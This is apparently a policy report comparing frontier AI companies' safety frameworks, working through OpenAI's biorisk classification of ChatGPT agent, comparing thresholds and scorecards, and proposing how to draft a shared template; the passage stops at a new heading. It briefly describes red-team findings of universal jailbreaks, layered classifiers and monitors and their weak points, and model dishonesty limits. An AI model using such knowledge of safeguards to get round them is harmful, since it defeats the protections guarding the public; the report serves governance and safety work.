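# Company AI safety frameworks and joint commitments as a basis for shared policy

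## What company safety frameworks are and how others come to use them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies and tests for severe risks in its most capable models, and what it will do if a model has a dangerous ability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes them all as corporate policies that outline how a company manages risk and make the case that it keeps risk at an acceptable level. The frameworks mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people,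 or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers need safety frameworks because new models can acquire abilities that nobody planned. In a statement for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. Unlike car makers, who know roughly what to crash-test, AI developers have to keep checking for abilities that their models may not have yet. It also helps to decide how to respond before the pressure of a product launch. The core of a framework is therefore a set of if-then rules that state what the company must do if a model has a given ability.

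### One threshold from start to finish

A working framework has six parts: a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard, a rule for halting, and someone who decides. They are easiest to understand through a real case. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk.

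The first step is a threat model, an account of who could do what harm, by which route, and where an AI model would help. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, the company can measure the relevant ability, the harm is severe, people could not have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021, and it is either immediate or impossible to undo. Biological weapons meet all five. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two routes to harm (a system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model). In one, a novice uses the model to acquire or make a known biological threat and deploy it, and in the other, an expert does. With outside biosecurity specialists, OpenAI then broke the path to a weapon into steps and looked for the critical ones, where failure would stop or badly delay an attacker and where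 AI could help most. It found that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, and this finding shaped much of what followed.

A capability threshold turns that story into a test that a model either meets or doesn't. OpenAI has two thresholds in biology, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. For the High threshold, OpenAI measures help against what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, every model might seem to add very little.

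Next the company has to find out which side of the line a model is on. OpenAI uses automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that signal a possible crossing, and slower "deep dives" with human experts. Many of the tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since the aim is to learn what the model can do and not what it is willing to do. The results for ChatGPT agent did not all point the same way:

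- On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the earlier models but stayed below the median expert's 42%.
- On unpublished questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, every model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%), and none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%).
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten hard literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four of them correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3.
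- Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with the system. They thought it might compress days of research into minutes, but also that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the launch as High anyway. It reasoned that its previous models had already been on the cusp, and that improvements that look minor individually add up. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking, a model in its GPT-5 family, the same precautionary treatment in almost the same words.

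The High classification required OpenAI to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to have safeguards against misuse in place before release. For ChatGPT agent, it built these safeguards in layers. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed help on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier flags all biology-related traffic, and a second, slower model judges whether a response is dangerous. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts and ban them. No single layer is very strong. On the hardest prompts from expert testers, training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, and on a deliberately difficult test set the slower model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. The safety claim depends on the layers working together, and on the finding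 that an attacker would need weeks of access, which would give somebody time to notice.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to break these defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran four rounds of testing and found seven universal attacks, which are single techniques that get around the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours testing the safeguards, found three partial vulnerabilities, and identified the heavy reliance on monitoring as a possible single point of failure. In another test, novices took quizzes about producing two biological agents, with and without the product. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed this study to detect only a large effect, so the result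 is decent evidence that the product doesn't greatly increase what a novice can do when the safeguards are on, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase.

The halting rule depends on the risk level. At High, OpenAI may not release a model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it must also halt further development until it has at least specified what adequate safeguards would be. Only the release condition applied to ChatGPT agent. The Critical rule stayed hypothetical until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had crossed the Critical line for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company would rework the framework.

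At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members, and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In the ChatGPT agent case, the group found the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the product. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 a model also had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

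In this case, outsiders helped with the threat model, wrote some of the tests and found some of the weaknesses, but none of them had a vote. The company chose the threshold, judged the evidence and declared its own safeguards good enough, using words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" that have no numerical definition. It erred on the side of caution, but it could probably have defended the opposite finding under the same text.

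### How the idea spread

The idea for these frameworks came in 2023 from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. In July of that year, seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. The first framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would like every frontier developer to adopt a policy of this kind and welcomed the British government's support for the idea.

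OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and later described it as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning the company's response. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) counts only three detailed policies in existence when sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to write one. Four more companies later made the same promise. The December 2025 update lists twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to have a framework, and the European Union had a code of practice that asks for one. In September 2026 six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord.

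Some of the borrowing is visible in the frameworks themselves. In footnotes to its 2025 revision, OpenAI acknowledges that its practice of writing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallels Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its five tests for deciding which risks to track. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is very similar to Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk. Both give thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples.

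Practices also spread between companies in less documented ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and likes the mechanism, but cautions that candidates who want to seem a good fit have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so rivals may get a false picture of what recruits care about. Outside praise can also help practices spread. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, presents the ChatGPT agent launch as a model for other developers, especially the decision to classify the system as High without waiting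 for proof.

### Five kinds of text

Frameworks, commitments, codes, standards and laws differ in who writes them and in what happens when a company does not comply, though people often speak of them as if they were interchangeable.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | The company, by its own word | Criticism and lost trust; a penalty only where a statute adds one |
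| Joint commitment | Several companies, usually with a government | The signatories, without legal duty | Public embarrassment, perhaps political pressure |
| Code of practice | Experts whom a public authority convenes, with industry taking part | The companies that sign | Loss of a ready way to show compliance with the law behind the code |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | Nobody, until a contract, customer or law demands it | A lost certificate or a lost contract |
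| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Fines or court orders |

The rows overlap in practice. California's statute requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so much of what the law enforces is what the company itself wrote. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, and note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. A company may now be fined for failing to follow what was once a statement of intent, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the wording vaguer. A developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, and signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

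Company frameworks also refer to existing standards. OpenAI, for example, says its practices for protecting model weights align with established security standards, including ISO 27001 and a catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards institute. No comparable standard yet covers the parts specific to AI, such as how to test a model for biological risk. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI offers to work out best practice with developers, hoping it could later inform formal standards, and adds that it does not seek to mandate anything.

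### The parties and what each wants

Developers have the most obvious stake. A framework that resembles everybody else's is easier to defend to customers, recruits and regulators, and developers can use rivals' documents as worked examples. They also have a reason to want rivals to adopt similar safeguards, because expensive safeguards on one company's model do less to reduce risk if a competitor releases an equally capable model without them. OpenAI has a competitor clause for this situation, under which it may adjust its own safeguards provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. If all the main developers followed the same practice, they would have less reason to use such a clause.

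Cloud companies and deployment partners put other developers' models into products and want to know what operational and legal risks they inherit. Some, such as Microsoft and Amazon, also build models and have their own frameworks. A model's safety can also depend partly on the companies that use it. OpenAI planned to give vetted life sciences customers a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent, and one of the remaining risks it listed was that the system's safety would then depend partly on those customers' security.

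Evaluators such as SecureBio, FAR.AI and METR want access, and thresholds similar enough that a test built for one developer is useful at the next. Governments want information they cannot easily get themselves. For the ChatGPT agent tests, OpenAI let the UK institute read its internal policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring model, neither of which is public. Regulators can also use company frameworks to find gaps in the law. Civil society groups get definite commitments to hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues also list investors, who want to know how exposed they are.

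These interests only partly overlap. Every party benefits from a common vocabulary, but developers also want wording that gives them flexibility, while evaluators and regulators want wording that an outsider can check. This difference causes much of the difficulty in writing a shared text.

### Who should write the rule?

The main argument for starting from company documents is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer has the model before anyone else, can remove its refusals to test what it is capable of, and sees what users try to do with it. An outsider would have struggled to write the details of the ChatGPT agent case, including which step of an attack a monitor would interrupt. Companies can also revise their documents quickly. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, applied the new version to a product in July, and promises a review at least once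 a year, a pace few legislatures could match.

The argument I find in the literature most useful for policy, though, concerns feasibility.

Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, such as detailed thresholds or outside auditors, its commitment is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical or premature. For example, by July 2025 OpenAI had applied strict biological safeguards to a product without first proving the danger, and had kept the product on sale. After that, it was hard for a developer to argue that nobody could do this.

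The objection to basing policy on company frameworks is that companies would be writing the rules that govern them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that circulated in the United States that November, argues that a handful of developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong. It proposes a government hazard scale modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies.

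The company texts give this objection some support. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions as serious as pausing development, and concluded that current frameworks may be more useful for a company's own learning than for letting outsiders hold it to account. Governments also know more than companies about some risks. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Fast revision also has a drawback, since companies can loosen their frameworks as quickly as they tighten them.

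Still, a government scale would need much of the same material. Officials who had six months to define a dangerous level of biological capability would almost certainly start with the thresholds and tests that developers and their outside evaluators have already tried. The objection is strongest at the end of the process, when a company with a product to sell decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, and much weaker against a threat model that outside biosecurity experts helped write. A shared rule could take its contents from company documents and have someone other than the company judge compliance.

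Building a shared practice this way starts with comparing the frameworks clause by clause, because a common template needs to draw on measures that at least one company has already accepted. The next steps are to bring developers, partners and governments together and agree on a joint text. Signatures are weak evidence of compliance, so someone must check what the companies actually do. It also helps to understand why a company would keep an expensive promise, a question on which older industries have a longer record. Frameworks also change, sometimes just when a clause begins to cost money, so a shared practice needs a plan for such changes before they happen. Lawmakers then have to choose which parts are firm enough to enforce with penalties, and those in California and Brussels have already begun.

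## Comparing frameworks and drawing a common template from them

The twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025 run to more than a hundred pages, and each company uses its own layout and vocabulary. A practical way to compare them is to split them into clauses containing one promise each, then check whether each clause states who acts, on what trigger, how, by when, and with what evidence. An outsider can tell whether the company has kept a promise if all five details are there, but if any is missing, the company can usually find a reading under which it complied.

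### Taking a clause apart

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" after a model's release, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

Nobody in particular does the updating here, or the deeming. The trigger is somebody's opinion that an update is necessary. "Updated" could mean a new footnote or the withdrawal of the model. There is no date, and the evidence is monitoring of an unspecified kind. Google DeepMind could leave a safety case untouched for two years without breaking this promise. A version that it could visibly break might read:

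> The head of frontier safety will review the safety case for every released model above a critical capability level every three months, and within 14 days of any confirmed attack that defeats the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The review will draw on misuse incidents, new tests of the safeguards and changes to the threat model. If the safeguards have fallen below the level on which the safety case relies, the company will restore that level within 30 days or withdraw the model from general access. It will publish the date and outcome of each review within two weeks and give the full record to its external auditor.

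Now a missed review leaves a gap in a public list of dates, and an auditor can check the outcomes against the record. Most parts have a precedent. The list of evidence is close to one in the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework. Naver, the South Korean internet company, has a three-month model evaluation cycle. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its policy, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits. The 14-day and 30-day limits are placeholders, and a company's engineers might have good reasons to want different ones.

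The rewrite has drawbacks. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, though they regard that exposure as part of accountability. A fixed 30-day deadline is also far too long for some attacks and too short for others. The company still decides what counts as a "confirmed" attack, although it has less discretion than before and outsiders can see where that discretion lies.

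Companies seem to answer the question about evidence worst of the five. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a study of how developers report chemical and biological tests, in which no model report met the study's standard criteria.

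Numerical limits make a company's commitments easier to check, but the limits can still be lenient. In passages that METR reproduces, xAI sets two limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must stay below one in two on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Anybody with the test could detect a breach of the MASK limit, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

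### What METR counted

METR's comparison of December 2025 sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
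| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Six of the twelve companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These six do not necessarily share a template, because METR counts whether a framework contains an element, not how strong it is. All twelve companies address accountability, but Stelling and colleagues found that seven of them do not mention internal audit. Nine address the timing of tests, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. METR's table is a good guide to which subjects a common template can cover without controversy, but a much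 weaker guide to what the companies have promised on each subject.

Several of its entries are also out of date. The December 2025 edition was still on METR's site in June 2026 and seems to be the latest. That edition used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so the count of eight for halting development needs rechecking. The entry for Anthropic's cyber category is no longer correct. Meta has also moved to a newer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

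OpenAI now has two frameworks. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and has added a public document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The new document's risk tiers cover cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. METR's entry for OpenAI includes neither manipulation nor loss of control among the tracked risks. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues left it out because they considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive, which is reasonable for a scoring exercise. Someone looking for template clauses should read both documents, because a company may have put the firmer wording in the one it wrote for regulators.

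### The same risk in four vocabularies

Almost every framework with capability thresholds has one for biological weapons, so this is the natural place to look for common ground. The table shows how four companies word theirs. Anthropic's wording is from version 3.2 of its policy, as reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

| Company and label | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
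|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
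| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one in the case of experts | Not stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without a human | Not stated in the threshold |
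| Microsoft, Critical | Experts, or low-skilled people | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or develop and deliver a known one | Not stated in the threshold |

Risk labels are a poor guide for comparing frameworks because companies define them differently. Suppose a model could guide someone with no scientific training through making and delivering a known agent. Microsoft would rate it Critical, but OpenAI would rate it High because its Critical level covers novel threats and full automation. A joint text that required certain safeguards "at High" would require different things of the two companies, and both could truthfully say they complied.

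Smaller differences between the frameworks matter too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft describe the attacker by skill, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's wording implies a similar level of expertise. They may be right, but a wealthy novice poses a different threat from a virologist with no money. OpenAI's High level covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also includes deploying it. A model that could help with production but not delivery might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

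The frameworks also use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI uses a fixed year. Amazon asks whether a model adds anything to publicly available research and tools, a baseline that rises as the tools improve. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art, including other AI models, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

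What a threshold means also depends on the judgement of the company applying it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for its Opus 4.7 model that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1. It also wrote that, on a literal reading of CB-2, Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. It nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2, because the literal reading did not match the danger the threshold was meant to capture, and said it would probably revise the wording. I think this is a serious warning for anyone who plans to copy a threshold into a template. The copied wording does not convey everything its author meant, so another company could apply it quite differently.

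Cyberattacks show what happens when one company has a threshold and another doesn't. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cyber, and Google DeepMind has a single level. Anthropic had put off setting a threshold, and in February 2026 it removed the category. Two months later both Anthropic and OpenAI had strong new models, which testers set loose on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as High and introduced the safeguards that go with that level. For the more capable model, Anthropic's framework required nothing in particular. (That doesn't tell us what Anthropic chose to do, only that its framework left the choice open.)

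Even where both companies have a threshold, they may be measuring different things. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could be High for OpenAI and still fall short of Google DeepMind's line. To translate between the two, they calculate the expected harm from each route of attack as

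$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm a success does. They work this out with and without AI, take the difference, and scale the result by how widely the developer releases the model. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview with public access, they get about $68 billion of additional harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own estimates, as they say repeatedly, so the figures are useful mainly for showing what somebody would need to measure.

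Their proposed common threshold doesn't depend on that sum. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its success rate on the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and test set-up. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval (an exact range for a success rate given a limited number of trials) to be above zero. But a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many other runs failed, so one lucky run is still enough. Requiring a lower end above 1% would solve the problem, since a model would then need at least two successes in ten runs.

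Still, this is the right kind of clause for a template, because an outside tester can apply it to any company's model and get a comparable answer. For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching for a break in the measured rate of AI progress, which they argue would cover the existing wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

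They also report that OpenAI's Critical level for cyber has no equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and rule out a common threshold there for now. This gap became more pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. But METR's wider set of excerpts includes a partial match from Microsoft's framework. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, given only a general goal, devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets by itself, while Microsoft's framework covers a model that enables a well-resourced expert to do much the same. Microsoft's version would probably apply sooner because it allows for a human expert.

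### What SaferAI scored

Comparing wording in this way shows which clauses are alike, but not which are good. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, but did not apply them. The most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks is the later study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately complete treatment, and 100% for an exemplary one, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will".

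The totals are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points | Best single company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | Anthropic, 49% |
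| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 | Anthropic, 41% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 | OpenAI, 28% |

The gap between the best existing clauses and what most AI companies have adopted is widest in governance, perhaps because banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run a risk committee or an internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best clauses are weak. No company says what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. A template can spread good governance clauses quickly, but someone still has to write good clauses for risk analysis.

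On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in capability. G42 has the strongest promise of external audits, NVIDIA holds regular safety drills, and Amazon names the encryption standards that protect its models. The leaders could learn from these examples. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may find it easier to make a promise when its models are unlikely to trigger it. A drafter should therefore check whether the company behind an impressive clause has ever had to act on it.

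The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. It scored documents rather than conduct. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's properties and test results), although it promised in its framework to share such results. A company with careful habits but a short framework would score badly. The criteria also give credit for having a threshold wherever it is set, so a company that sets its thresholds far too high can still do well. Scoring took judgement, though several researchers reviewed every score and the team published its reasoning. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

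A company's score depends heavily on what is being scored. This study puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that looks beyond frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced. Someone drafting a template will get the least from the ranking and the most from the appendix, which has quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

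### Three ways to build a template

Once the clauses have scores, there are several ways to choose among them. Imagine three companies and four equally weighted criteria:

| | Thresholds | Safeguard tests | Halting rule | External audit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Company B | 0 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 21.25 |
| Company C | 25 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 35 |
| Common minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
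| Median company (C) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 35 |
| Peer ceiling | 75 | 50 | 25 | 90 | 60 |

The common minimum takes the lowest score on each criterion. Every company can sign it immediately because none has to change anything, and it may deter companies from slipping further. But its average score is only 2.5, far below even the weakest company's 21.25, because each company has a different weak point and the minimum includes all of them. It also lets the company that has done least lower the standard for everyone. If a fourth company joined with an empty framework, the common minimum would fall to zero.

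Anterola and colleagues also argue for a minimum, but they would set it by shared measurement and leave every company free to be stricter. Such a minimum can be higher than what the weakest company does now, and it does not fall when a weaker company joins.

Choosing the median company means adopting C's whole framework. Its parts should fit together, because one organisation wrote them to do so and has presumably tried to work under them. But the template would also inherit C's gaps, including the lack of a halting rule. Taking the median on each criterion instead gives 25, 25, 25 and 50, for an average of 31.25. This is slightly lower than C's score, but no criterion scores zero. Either way, most companies would need to make moderate changes, and the template can be presented as ordinary practice, which makes it easier to defend to a reluctant legal department.

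The peer ceiling, which takes the best score on each criterion, is 60. It is arguably feasible because some company has already accepted each clause, but that doesn't establish that one company could accept all of them together. A firm that can afford strict audits because it spends little on testing may not be able to afford extensive testing as well. Stelling and colleagues say they don't know whether a practice that works for one company would work for another.

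Some of the best practices can be combined. A company can have regular testing, external audits, protection for whistleblowers and a public record of changes, and each adds to the others. Other practices conflict, such as those that set who makes the final decision. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes it. At OpenAI, executives decide and the board may reverse their decisions. Anthropic's version 2.2 left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Each of these arrangements earned a high mark on some criterion, but a company that copied all three would have conflicting rules about who decides. A template therefore has to use only one of them, even if that lowers its total score.

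A drafter should also borrow each safeguard together with the threshold that triggers it. Google DeepMind ties its security levels to its own capability levels and gives reasons for each pairing. Those reasons may no longer hold if the security levels are attached to OpenAI's thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats if-then commitments, which pair a threshold with a safeguard, as a key part of the frameworks.

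On balance, I would start from the strongest commitment any company has made on each topic and work down. The drafter would remove clauses that conflict, check that each remaining clause comes from a company with some experience of keeping it, and use the median commitment where no company has that experience. Starting from the common minimum and working up is much harder, because every improvement then looks like a new demand on at least one company.

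### How a template fails

The easiest mistake in drawing up a common template is to copy the frameworks' headings and leave out their thresholds. Two METR texts are good starting points. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on the EU's code of practice and on METR's common elements, and anyone may reuse it freely. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are still well behind the leaders'. It requires a company to run its full evaluation process at least every six months, and again for any model trained with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt further frontier development.

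However, the template leaves blank the thresholds that would trigger these steps. METR gives reference scores for some of the tests but lets the company choose its own limit. For chemical and biological weapons, the template has a line to fill in. This is honest, since METR can't know what suits every developer and presents its drafts as illustrations, not recommendations. But a company could fill the blanks with vague words and still publish a document with every heading that a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who applies the five questions will quickly find the gap, because the clause has an actor, an action, a deadline and a form of evidence, but no usable trigger.

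A template can also spread the gaps its sources share. None of the twelve companies has a real process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. All twelve scored 0% on the second of these, so the peer ceiling is also 0% and can't fill the gap. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, companies also often fail to say whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker, so their tests may underestimate what an expert could do with the model. Comparing companies exposes such a mistake when only one makes it, but once they have all adopted the same text, the mistake starts to look like the accepted method. A template therefore needs some clauses from outside the companies, for example ones drawn from the aviation and nuclear power practices that Stelling and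 colleagues used as their benchmark.

Small developers have a different problem, which is cost. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices are expensive, and so is security that can withstand a state's hackers. METR's pre-frontier template sensibly starts with cheap public benchmarks. The expensive measures apply only when a model's scores reach a set level, or when a developer has trained the model specially on chemical or biological data. But METR deliberately set its example level below the state of the art of early 2024, and many models that small companies train today would probably exceed it. Their developers would then have to take the more demanding measures, which METR describes as less developed and possibly inadequate for the most advanced models. Updating the level to stay a fixed distance behind the leading models would let more small developers avoid the expensive measures,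 but the capability permitted without those measures would rise every year.

Deployers, the companies that build products on other companies' models, fit the existing texts worst. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the main frameworks set out what developers must do as capability rises but contain little about who downstream may obtain that capability. A deployer usually can't halt a model's training or secure its weights, so two of METR's nine elements do not apply to it. But it knows who its customers are and what they do with the product. For a deployer, the trigger might be a new model version from the supplier or a suspicious pattern of requests. Whoever controls the accounts would then act, and the evidence would be in logs that the developer may never see. A template for deployers should therefore specify when those logs go to the developer and who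 sends them.

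## Bringing developers, partners and governments together

Someone has to fill in a template's blanks, settle disputes about its wording and update it when models change. If one company does all of this, the template is effectively that company's own framework. Rivals can set up a joint body instead, but then they have to decide who may join, who pays, who votes, what stays confidential, what is published and what role government has.

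### Designing a joint body

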